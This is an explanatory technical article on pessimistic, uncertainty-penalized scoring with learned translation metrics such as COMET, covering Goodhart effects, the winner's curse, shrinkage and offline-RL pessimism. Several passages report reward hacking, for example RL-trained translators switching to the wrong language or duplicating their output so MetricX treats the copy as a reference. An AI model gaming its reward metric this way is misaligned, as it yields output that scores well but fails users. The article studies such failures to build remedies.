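# Uncertainty-penalized and conservative scoring with learned evaluation metrics

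## Learned metrics, optimization pressure and the idea of a pessimistic score

A learned metric is a neural network, trained on human ratings, that predicts how people would judge generated text. Researchers in machine translation first used such metrics to compare systems, since human raters are slow and expensive. They now also use them to build systems, either by generating several translations and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating, or by training the translation model to produce outputs that score well. Both uses make the metric's mistakes matter more, because they favour translations that the metric overrates. Uncertainty-penalized scoring, also called conservative or pessimistic scoring, is a proposed remedy that estimates how unreliable each predicted rating is and lowers the rating by that amount before using it.

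### How a metric learns from human ratings

Older metrics such as BLEU count the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, so a good translation in different words scores badly. COMET, the most widely studied learned metric in translation, replaces the counting with a trained prediction. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe a network that takes three texts: the source, the candidate translation and the reference. A pretrained multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, encodes each text separately, giving a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. A learned weighting merges the layers, and averaging over the tokens leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the candidate and *r* for the reference. The network then joins these into one long vector,

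x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and differences bring out where the candidate departs from the source or the reference. A small feed-forward network on top, the regression head, turns x into a single number, and training minimizes the mean squared error between that number and a human score.

The human scores come in several kinds. In a direct assessment, a rater gives a whole segment one number on a continuous scale. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark individual errors and grade their severity. Rei and colleagues count 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, scale the total by sentence length and subtract it from 100. They trained their 2020 regression models on MQM scores and on how much editing each translation needed, and used direct assessments only for a variant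 that ranks translations. The public COMET model used in many later experiments is a regression model trained on direct assessments.

The MQM version of COMET was trained on only about 12,000 rated segments. On English–German test pairs from 2019, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.398, against 0.248 for BLEU. These correlations mean that COMET put the better translation first in about 70% of pairs, compared with about 62% for BLEU, which is a clear improvement but still leaves about 30% in the wrong order.

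A new text has no reference translation, so quality estimation models such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi score a translation by comparing it only with its source.

Training a chatbot involves a very similar object, the reward model. It is usually a language model with an added output that gives one number per answer, and its training data are pairs of answers with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a probability of preference,

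P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, whereas a COMET score has a human scale behind it.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics address the same problem but rarely cite each other, with cross-field citations making up less than 10% of the total. As a test, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, then three years old, on a reward-model benchmark of difficult translation pairs. It chose correctly in 86% of English–Chinese cases, ahead of GPT-4o at 80%, but in only 59% of Chinese–English cases, where GPT-4o reached 77%. The two fields are similar enough that a failure found in one is worth checking for in the other.

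### Two ways to maximize a metric

The simplest way to optimize against a metric is best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates for the same input, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Translation researchers call this reranking. A related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, keeps the candidate with the highest average similarity to the other candidates, which stand in for the missing references. If COMET measures the similarity, this method also optimizes against COMET, and the computation required grows with the square of N.

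Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The model samples a group of outputs for one input, the metric scores them, and the training step makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Most such training includes a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in their experiments that the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

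An example shows why both methods find overrated outputs. Suppose ten candidate translations all deserve 70 points out of 100, and the metric errs by 10 points on each, independently and with equal chance of erring up or down. The metric is right on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten receives 80 is 1,023 in 1,024, so best-of-ten almost always returns a translation that scores 80 and deserves 70. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect more gradually, by making translations that score 80 more probable. If the upward errors have a common cause, such as a bias toward longer sentences, the model will produce longer and longer sentences.

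If one of the ten texts is replaced with a copy of the source, the copy should score 20. But the metric's training data contained few such texts, and its score for this one is off by 65 points. Half the time the error is upward, so the copy scores 85 and beats the other nine.

Gao and colleagues treat these as two different mechanisms. In the first, the metric's score is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is the apparent gain times

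Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

so with equal variances half of any apparent improvement is real. This is regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. True quality still rises under it, only more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, something else has to happen, and the likeliest candidate is extremal Goodhart: optimization drives the outputs away from the metric's training data, to a region where the learned relation between text and rating no longer holds.

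### Overoptimization in measurements

Quality does fall in practice. Overoptimization is the name for the stage at which the metric's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or declines. To measure it cheaply, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. Its verdict is the gold score, the score that an experiment takes as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

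- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 6 for a thousand candidates and 10 for 60,000, so even a very large N produces only a modest divergence. Larger reward models had smaller β, and more training comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart.

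How much more data helps is a question that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up. In their simplified model, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a divergence K can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimization beyond roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons therefore buys nothing. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, fit the predicted dependence on M closely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. More ratings are thus a slow remedy, which makes it attractive to use the existing ones better. The bound covers every use of the same comparisons, however, including a pessimistic one.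 Within this model, pessimism could bring a system closer to the ceiling or prevent the decline after the peak, but it could not lift the ceiling.

The translation evidence has the advantage of using human raters. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), a reranker chose among 200 English–Russian candidates by COMET-QE score. The COMET score of the output rose from 0.536 to 0.621, while the average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.62 to 3.25. A separate expert annotation found 80 critical errors, compared with 49 under ordinary decoding. Choosing by learned metrics can also raise human ratings. When the same study first combined several quality estimation models with the translation model's own probability and then applied minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET, the human rating rose to 3.72.

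Reinforcement learning can fail much more severely. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model on the score of MetricX, a strong metric that works with or without a reference. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In one example, the model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, but a Korean version received 97.90 from xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET that scores up to 100, and −2.36 from MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on COMET-type scores alone also raised those scores while BLEU dropped. A drop in BLEU is weak evidence by itself, since BLEU also drops for good paraphrases, but the study traces this one to vague wording and copied source words.

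### The pessimistic score

In the invented example, the error on the copied source was much larger than the error on the ordinary translations. If every score came with an estimate of its likely error, a system could subtract that estimate from the score. An ordinary translation at 80 would drop to 70 and the copy at 85 would drop to 20, so the ordinary translation would score higher. A pessimistic score is one lowered in this way where the metric is uncertain. The estimate can come from the spread of several separately trained metrics (an ensemble), from repeated runs of one metric with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or from a model trained to predict the error directly.

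*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) compares two Russian translations of the English sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" One translation means roughly "that's not willing to work". Human raters gave it −0.815 on a standardized scale, but COMET gave it 0.586. The paper's version of COMET with confidence intervals produced a range from −0.92 to 1.22, wide enough to include the human rating. For the better translation, the range was 0.673 to 1.374. The plain COMET scores of the two translations differ by 0.46, while the lower ends of their intervals differ by almost 1.6. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the intervals are this helpful.

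A pessimistic score works only if the estimated error is large where the actual error is large, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Liu and colleagues found that a small model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the candidate, so it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Metrics in an ensemble trained on the same input format could well all give such an output a high score, in which case subtracting their disagreement would change the result very little.

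### Two kinds of uncertainty

A metric's uncertainty has two kinds of causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two competent raters may give the same translation 60 and 85, and further training can't help the metric predict which of them will rate the next one. A reference that is poor, or that happens to be worded differently from a good candidate, has a similar effect. The reference for the Russian sentence above was "Не получится", while the good candidate read "Это не сработает". Both are correct, but they share only the word for "not".

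Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the metric has not learned, and more data could reduce it. It arises when a metric trained on news articles has to score a customer's chat message. It also arises when a metric scores a free but correct translation of an idiom, which Glushkova and colleagues note is easy to confuse with a hallucination (content the translator made up).

*Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) gives a way to estimate both at once. The metric outputs two numbers, a score q and a variance σ² for the noise it expects around that score, and runs M times with dropout switched on. The total is then

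total variance = variance of q₁, …, q_M + average of σ₁², …, σ_M².

The first term estimates the epistemic part and the second the aleatoric part.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are not interchangeable in a pessimistic score. Extremal Goodhart concerns outputs unlike the training data, where epistemic uncertainty ought to be high. Aleatoric uncertainty may be high for a good translation because tastes differ, so a system that subtracts it will tend to favour blander translations.

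### The metric's uncertainty and the translator's

Much work on uncertainty in translation concerns the model that writes the translation rather than the metric that scores it. Unsupervised quality estimation takes the translation model's confidence as a sign of quality and needs no human ratings. Glushkova and colleagues cite earlier work that ran the translation model repeatedly with dropout and found that lower variance in its output went with better translations. The UvA-MT entry at WMT25, the 2025 round of the field's annual shared tasks, also relies on the translation model's uncertainty.

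Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, also model uncertainty in the generator's weights. They draw candidates from several versions of the translation model and choose the one that agrees best with the whole pool. On an English–German task, using four separately trained models raised the COMET score from 76.60 to 77.94 with the same number of comparisons. The method keeps the function that measures agreement fixed and does not lower a candidate's score to account for the chance that this function misjudges it.

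A translation model's uncertainty can easily be high when the metric's is low, and vice versa. The model may give similar probabilities to two good translations that any metric scores reliably. Conversely, a model that reinforcement learning has trained to write Korean instead of Chinese does so with high probability, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

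## What subtracting uncertainty does to the choice of the best candidate

There are four common formulas for combining a metric's score with the uncertainty it reports for that score. Let m be the average of the scores that several metrics give one candidate, and s the standard deviation of those scores.

- The lower confidence bound is m − k·s, where k sets the strength of the penalty.
- The variance penalty gives m − λ·s², with λ in the same role.
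- The ensemble minimum keeps only the lowest of the scores.
- The lower quantile is a value that the true quality probably exceeds, for instance with a probability of 75%.

None of them is specific to language. In *Offline Contextual Bandits for Wireless Network Optimization*, Suau, Agapitos and colleagues (2021) used the lower confidence bound to choose settings for mobile-phone cells. They trained five neural networks to predict data speed, each on a different random resample of the same records, and searched for the settings with the highest m − k·s. With a larger k, the search found settings on which the networks' predictions differed less, but the predicted gain in speed was also smaller. They had not yet tried the settings on the live network, so we don't know how much of the forgone gain was real.

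### Three candidates and five metrics

Suppose five metrics score translation A 0.92, 0.90, 0.55, 0.88 and 0.95, and translation B 0.82, 0.80, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.79. A has the higher mean (0.84 against 0.81) but also the higher standard deviation (0.147 against 0.014). A third translation, C, contains a serious error that all five metrics miss, and they score it 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.93.

| Rule | A | B | C |
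|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.924 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.829 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Second-lowest score (25% quantile of the five) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Between A and B, A ranks higher under the mean, the variance penalty and the quantile, and B ranks higher under the other two rules. The five scores aren't enough to determine which ranking is right. B is the better choice if the metric that gave 0.55 did so because of a mistranslated name, but A is better if that metric is just worse than the others.

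The variance penalty changes little here because the standard deviation is below one, so its square is even smaller. B overtakes A only if λ exceeds 1.4, whereas with the lower confidence bound any k above 0.23 is enough. The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the metric's scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same five scores have a variance of 216, so with λ = 0.5 A drops from 84 to −24 and B wins easily. A value of λ from one study therefore cannot be reused in another unless the metrics share a scale.

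The 25% quantile depends on how one computes it. The 0.55 does not affect the quantile taken directly from the five scores. But a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the scores gives a quantile of 0.741 for A and 0.800 for B, which reverses the order.

Taking the minimum score becomes a harsher rule as the ensemble grows, even if nobody intends it. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies metrics that only accept or reject an answer, and considers the extreme case of taking the minimum over every metric that fits the training data. If at least one of these metrics rejects each candidate, all candidates receive 0 and the minimum gives no basis for choosing between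 them. The paper's method instead learns to compare answers in pairs and runs a tournament among the candidates.

C comes first under every rule in the table. It has a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation than B, so no value of k or λ puts B ahead. Members of real ensembles do share such errors, since they are usually trained on the same ratings.

### The winner's curse

One reason for lowering scores has nothing to do with strange texts. Even if each score is right on average, the highest of several is too high, as with the ten equally good translations of which one almost always scored 80. This is the winner's curse, which decision analysts also know as the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that holds for errors of any shape. Let i be the candidate with the highest score and j the one that is truly best. Then

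score(i) − quality(i) ≥ score(i) − quality(j) ≥ score(j) − quality(j).

The first step holds because no candidate is better than j, and the second because no candidate scores higher than i. The last difference is zero on average, since j is the best candidate regardless of the scores. The first difference, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality, is therefore at least zero on average.

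For three equally good options with independent normal errors, the overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and for ten it is 1.54. It shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an overstatement of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, where the original paper had 0.22. At that spacing, the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the overstatement is 0.21.

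These figures assume that the errors on different candidates are independent. If a metric overrates every translation of a sentence by ten points, the scores are wrong, but their order is right and the winner's lead is not exaggerated, so an error shared by all the candidates is harmless. The error on C is harmful because all five metrics make it on C but not on its rivals.

### Shrinkage and the lower confidence bound

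The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to combine each score with what one knew beforehand. Suppose that the true quality q of candidates follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that the score adds independent normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of q given the score is, apart from a constant,

−(q − μ)² / 2τ² − (score − q)² / 2σ².

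It is highest where (q − μ)/τ² = (score − q)/σ², and solving for q gives the best estimate,

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (score − μ).

The formula moves every score toward the average, and it moves noisier scores a larger fraction of the way. The fraction of a score's distance from the average that remains is the share of an apparent improvement that is real, which also determines the size of the regressional Goodhart effect. The resulting estimate equals the average true quality of all candidates with that score and noise level, so the candidate with the highest estimate is, on average, as good as its estimate. No other rule that uses the same information selects candidates with higher average quality.

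Shrinkage and a lower confidence bound both adjust noisy scores more than precise ones, but they can select different candidates. The example here uses a scale from 0 to 100, with μ = 70, τ = 10 and k = 1 for the bound. It compares candidates whose scores have a noise of 10 points with others whose scores have a noise of 2.

| Pair | Score and noise | Shrinkage estimate | Lower confidence bound |
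|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 80 ± 10 | **75.0** | 70 |
| | 74 ± 2 | 73.8 | **72** |
| Excellent candidates | 95 ± 10 | 82.5 | **85** |
| | 86 ± 2 | **85.4** | 84 |
| Weak candidates | 60 ± 10 | **65.0** | 50 |
| | 62 ± 2 | 62.3 | **60** |

The lower confidence bound subtracts the same ten points from every noisy score, whereas shrinkage subtracts more the further the score lies above the average, because an extreme score is more likely to contain an error in the candidate's favor. The bound therefore penalizes good candidates too much and excellent ones too little. For weak candidates, shrinkage raises the uncertain score, so when all translations of a difficult sentence look poor, the one with the least reliable score is probably the better choice.

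Shrinkage depends on knowing μ, τ and σ, and a wrong prior brings back part of the winner's curse. For this reason, Mudd and colleagues (2025), who study the winner's curse in large-scale online experiments, designed their Bayesian estimates to be less sensitive to the choice of prior. A lower confidence bound is easier to use because it needs no prior, but without one there is no obvious value for k.

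### When uncertainty cannot change the choice

Uncertainty affects the choice of candidate only when it differs between candidates for the same input. If all of them are equally uncertain, a lower confidence bound subtracts the same number from each score, and shrinkage applies the same increasing function to each, so both preserve the order. A metric's uncertainty estimates may be accurate, high for legal texts and low for weather reports, without improving the choice among ten translations of one legal sentence. Those estimates could still help decide whether a person should check the result.

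In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite the instructions for their own tasks, four versions at a time, and compared the versions on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winner's lead over its group's average on held-out questions was only 1 to 51% of the lead first measured. A shrinkage factor estimated from the loop's own records brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of the held-out value, while the unshrunk lead at 16 questions was off by 5.0 points. Yet over whole runs, a Bayesian rule for accepting new versions did no better than accepting whatever scored higher, so a better estimate of the winner's quality does not necessarily produce a better winner. Their formula treats the versions in a group as equally noisy, so it can change whether the winner is adopted but not which version wins. It also does not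 cover reusing the same questions from round to round, as they did.

Another response to the curse is to select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold for best-of-N and similar methods. Selecting beyond this threshold moves the output further from the original model without increasing the true reward. Regressional Goodhart produces no such threshold when the noise is normal and equal across candidates, so finding one in practice suggests that the noise is unequal, that the errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, or that the metric fails on unusual texts.

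### A metric that needs no penalty

The noise in these calculations is error that training has not averaged out of the metric's scores. In principle, a metric's scores could already include the shrinkage. When raters disagree about a text, their average rating is the single number with the smallest expected squared error, so a metric trained to minimize squared error, such as COMET, is trained toward that average. If the metric returned the true expected rating for every input, the highest-scoring candidate would also have the highest expected rating, and its score would not overstate that rating. Any penalty that changed the choice would then make the result worse on average.

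This also holds for epistemic uncertainty, at least for an ideal metric. If the metric averaged over every possibility the ratings don't rule out, weighting each by its probability, its mean would already be the right number to maximize. A penalty can therefore be justified only by the ways real metrics fall short of this ideal, or by the harm that particular mistakes cause.

One shortcoming of a learned metric is misfit. A network has limited capacity and is trained on a limited number of ratings, so it scores some texts too high, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate favors those texts. The other shortcoming is distribution shift. Squared error is averaged over the training texts, so a kind of text that makes up one in a million of them has almost no influence on it, but optimization may produce that kind constantly. An ideal metric would fall back on its prior when scoring an unfamiliar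 text, and under that prior a random string of words is probably a bad translation. A neural network has no such fallback and may give the string a score of 0.9. Subtracting uncertainty is a makeshift replacement for the missing prior, and it works if unfamiliar texts tend to be worse than their scores suggest.

That condition can fail. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that a pessimistic method may be too conservative where the reward model already underestimates the true reward by a large margin.

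### When overrating costs more than underrating

Even an accurate metric may deserve a penalty if its errors have unequal costs. Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016), in *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, give the example of a project manager whose translators have little experience in correcting machine output. Passing them a bad translation does more harm than withholding a usable one. Suppose that overrating by one point costs w times as much as underrating by one point, and let F be the probability that the true quality lies below the estimate. Raising the estimate slightly costs w with probability F and saves 1 with probability 1 − F. The best estimate is where the two balance, at wF = 1 − F, and so

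F = 1 / (1 + w).

If overrating is three times as bad as underrating, the best estimate is the 25% quantile, which for a normal distribution lies 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. Subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) is right for someone who considers overrating 5.3 times as bad as underrating, and subtracting two (k = 2) is right for someone who considers it 43 times as bad.

The variance penalty follows from a different loss function. If overrating by e points gives a loss of exp(we) − we − 1, the loss grows exponentially for large overestimates but only by about w per point for large underestimates. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the best estimate is the mean minus wσ²/2, so λ is w/2. In the example of A and B, λ = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1. The loss is then 0.0052 for overrating by 0.1 and 0.0048 for underrating by 0.1. These are nearly equal, so the scoring is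 hardly pessimistic, which explains why A stayed ahead.

Beck and colleagues tested both estimates on three collections of machine translations, with between 858 and 2,828 sentences each. They used Gaussian processes to predict a probability distribution over the time a professional needed to correct each sentence. A longer time means a worse translation, so a pessimistic estimate was a higher one. They compared standard Gaussian processes with "warped" ones, which learn a transformation of the time scale and so put little probability on negative times.

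When underestimating the time was penalized three times as heavily as overestimating it, the best warped model had a lower average loss than the standard one in all three collections: 1.528 against 1.633 for English–Spanish, 0.886 against 0.901 for French–English and 2.042 against 2.120 for English–German. Under the exponential loss, the warped models did worse in all three. For English–Spanish, their average loss was at least 3.251, against 3.009 for the standard model. Beck and colleagues suspect that the warped models' smaller variances moved the predictions too little in the safe direction, which the exponential loss penalized heavily. The variance formula is also exact only for normal distributions, and the warped models' distributions are not normal.

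All the models compared used the pessimistic estimate suited to the cost, so the comparison does not show how much that estimate improved on a plain median or mean. It does show that a pessimistic estimate depends on the shape of the predicted distribution, and that the variance penalty is the more fragile of the two.

When discarding a good translation does more harm than keeping a bad one, an optimistic estimate can be the better choice. Beck and colleagues recommend one for a shop that automatically translates product reviews, because the shop may lose sales by discarding usable translations.

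This argument doesn't directly apply to best-of-N selection. The cost function is for someone who has to state an estimate, or use it to accept or reject a translation. A system that must return one of ten translations states no estimate, and it should rank them by the mean if every point of quality is worth the same to the user. A penalty makes sense if a drop from 60 to 40 hurts the user more than a rise from 80 to 100 helps. If the value of quality q is −exp(−2λq) and the uncertainty is normal, ranking by expected value gives exactly the same order as ranking by the mean minus λ times the variance. This value function may suit a medical leaflet, where no amount of elegant phrasing makes up for a wrong dose.

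### Learning from a fixed set of data

The most common theoretical argument for pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards and cannot try new actions. A metric trained on a finished collection of ratings has much the same limitation. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) illustrate the problem using a set of options that the record covers unevenly. If an option has been tried n times and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, its average reward has a standard error of 1/√n.

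Suppose a good option with a true value of 1 appears 100 times in the record, and 20 bad options with a true value of 0 appear once each. The good option's average will be close to 1. Each bad option has a 16% chance of exceeding 1 by luck, so the probability that at least one of them has a higher average than the good one is about 97%. Subtracting three standard errors lowers the good option's score by 0.3 and each bad option's by 3, which reduces that probability to about 0.2%.

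Reinforcement learning that can still experiment does the opposite and adds a bonus for uncertainty, since trying an uncertain option brings new information. Jin and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty. Their guarantee needs a margin b for each option that is at least as large as the error of its score, for all options at once. If i is the option with the highest score minus margin and j is truly the best, then

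quality(j) − quality(i) ≤ quality(j) − [score(i) − b(i)] ≤ quality(j) − [score(j) − b(j)] ≤ 2b(j).

The loss from a wrong choice is at most twice the uncertainty margin subtracted from the best option's score, however poorly the data cover the bad options. For decisions in several steps, the bound becomes a sum of such margins along the path the best strategy would take. Jin and colleagues also prove that in a class of problems with linear structure, no method can have a better worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

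For text, the margin is hard to set because it would have to cover the metric's error on every candidate, including C. The ensemble's spread on C is 0.006. If C's correct score is 0.30, the metric's error is a hundred times that spread, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Pessimism is not the only optimal rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that the theory singles out pessimism at all. They consider rules that choose the option with the highest

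average reward + α/√n,

where n is the number of times the option appears in the record. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α favours uncertain options. For a given set of counts, they prove that every α within a certain range around zero has the same worst-case guarantee, and that no rule of any kind can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. By this standard optimism, neutrality and pessimism are equally good. They also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every individual problem, because any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than necessary on some other.

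This does not contradict the proof by Jin and colleagues, who judge a method relative to how well the data cover the best choice. Xiao and colleagues consider a similar standard, which compares the loss with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. They show that pessimism is nearly optimal by this standard and that the other two rules are not. The disagreement is about whether this kind of standard is the right one.

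Which rule works best depends on which options the data cover. Choosing by lower confidence bound (pessimism) does well if the data cover at least one good option well. Optimism does better if the data cover the bad options thoroughly and the good ones poorly. In simulations with randomly chosen coverage, the two rules were even with two options, and the share of cases in which pessimism was best quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew. This is a practical argument for pessimism, but it depends on an assumption about which options the data cover.

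For a translation metric, the guess that unfamiliar candidates are worse is usually reasonable, since the training data contain many competent translations and few of the bizarre ones that optimization finds. The guess becomes doubtful when the metric was trained on the output of older, weaker systems and is used to judge a much better one. The best candidates may then be unfamiliar, and a penalty would favor those that resemble the older systems' output.

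### Why rater noise should not count

The penalty in this theory is α/√n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, no matter how much the individual rewards vary. An option with highly variable results that has been tried 10,000 times has almost no penalty, because its average is known. The penalty therefore reflects only epistemic uncertainty, but several of the methods that supply uncertainties for text metrics do not separate this from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model trained to predict how far a metric will be from a single human rating learns the raters' disagreements along with the metric's errors.

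Half the raters might give a bold translation of a joke 95 and the other half 65, while nearly everyone gives a plain translation about 76. The metric estimates the two averages, 80 and 76, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, and predicts rater noise of 15 points for the bold version and 3 for the plain one. Adding the variances gives total standard deviations of 15.1 and 3.6, so a penalty of one standard deviation leaves the bold version at 64.9 and the plain one at 72.4. The system returns the plain version, although its average rating is 4 points lower. If the penalty covered only the epistemic uncertainty about the averages, the scores would be 78 and 74, and the system would return the bold version. Collecting more ratings would not correct the mistaken choice, because the raters would still disagree.

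Reference translations can cause a similar loss, since a metric's noise estimate may well be higher for a correct candidate worded differently from the reference. Penalizing total uncertainty would then favour candidates close to the reference, as BLEU does.

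## UA-COMET: confidence intervals from repeated runs of a translation metric

In 2021, Glushkova and colleagues built UA-COMET, a version of COMET that returns a confidence interval around each score. The only earlier work they knew of on uncertainty in quality estimation, such as that of Beck and colleagues, used Gaussian processes, which are hard to combine with a neural network. Glushkova and colleagues did not use the intervals to choose among candidate translations, but their procedure provides the standard deviation needed to compute a pessimistic score.

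### From one score to an interval

UA-COMET first uses dropout to obtain many scores for the same translation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training so that the network does not rely on a few of them. Users normally turn it off after training, but Glushkova and colleagues leave it on with a probability of 0.1 and run COMET 100 times on the same source, candidate and reference. Each run omits different units, so the scores differ slightly. The runs behave like 100 slightly different metrics that all fit the training ratings, and the hope is that their scores will be close together on familiar texts and spread out on unfamiliar ones. Dropout had to act on the whole network, including the language model that encodes the text, because restricting it to the later layers was ineffective.

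The alternative to dropout is a deep ensemble of five metrics. Four are new copies of COMET trained with different random seeds, and the fifth is the public model. Each has 583 million parameters, and each new copy took about 34 hours to train on one GPU. The ensemble needs five runs per translation, compared with the 100 used with dropout. But its members all start from the same pretrained language model, which is another reason they may share errors.

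The second step fits a normal distribution to the scores, using their mean μ and variance σ². The 95% interval extends from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. Taking the interval from the percentiles of the 100 scores instead worked about as well.

Of the two Russian translations of "That's not going to work", UA-COMET gave the worse one a mean score of 0.149 and the better one 1.023. The widths of its intervals imply standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.18, respectively. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives −0.40 and 0.84, which widens the gap from 0.87 to 1.24. But plain COMET already ranked the two correctly, so the penalty would not have changed the choice.

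### How recalibration can flatten a penalty

The raw spread of the runs is not a reliable guide to the size of the errors. It changes with the dropout probability, the number of runs and the language pair. Glushkova and colleagues therefore replace the variance by

σ²_new = ασ² + β,

and choose α and β so that the intervals fit the human ratings of a validation set. The constant β can stand in for errors that the runs do not reveal, such as noise in the ratings.

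A large β makes the intervals better calibrated on average but shrinks the differences between candidates' standard deviations. Suppose two candidates have raw standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the less certain one leads by 0.1 points. With α = 4 and β = 0, the new standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting these from the scores lowers the leader's score by 0.2 points more than its rival's, so the rival wins. With α = 1 and β = 0.36, the standard deviations are 0.61 and 0.63, and the leader stays ahead.

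The problem affects the lower confidence bound but not the variance penalty, where β subtracts the same amount from every candidate and so doesn't change their ranking, and α only changes the effective strength λ. The paper gives no values for α and β, so its results do not show how much of the variation between candidates remains. Anyone using UA-COMET for selection could avoid the problem by subtracting k times the raw standard deviation instead and tuning k.

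### Four tests of an uncertainty estimate

Glushkova and colleagues judge the uncertainty by four measures, which later papers on translation metrics also use.

- The uncertainty correlation is the Pearson correlation between σ and the absolute error |human rating − μ|. It is high if the metric assigns wide intervals to the translations it misjudges most.
- The expected calibration error compares stated with actual coverage. An 80% interval should contain the human rating 80% of the time. The measure averages the absolute discrepancy over 100 confidence levels, so zero is ideal.
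- Sharpness is the average σ². Despite the name, a lower value means sharper, that is narrower, intervals.
- The negative log-likelihood is the average of ½ log(2πσ²) + (human rating − μ)²/(2σ²). Lower is better. The second term grows when a narrow interval misses the rating, and the first when an interval is needlessly wide.

The negative log-likelihood can show differences between models that are hard to see in their average error. When Beck and colleagues replaced a logarithmic transformation of French–English editing times with a learned one, the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.855 to 0.751, while the average error of the predictions fell only from 0.493 to 0.482.

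For a pessimistic score, the uncertainty correlation is the most relevant of the four, but even perfect uncertainty estimates would not raise it to 1. Suppose half of all translations have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the other half have a standard deviation of 10, and the metric estimates the standard deviation correctly for every translation. The correlation is then only 0.39, because many translations in the less reliable half still get accurate scores. A correlation of 0.3 can therefore be respectable, depending on how much the true reliability varies.

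### Good calibration with a useless ranking

Calibration error is an average over the whole test set, so it can be low even when the intervals do not distinguish safe scores from risky ones. If a metric puts equally wide intervals around its scores for 50 easy-to-score translations and 50 hard ones, the intervals might contain the human rating for 49 of the easy translations and 31 of the hard ones. That is 80 out of 100, exactly the right coverage for an 80% interval, but a penalty based on these intervals would not change any ranking.

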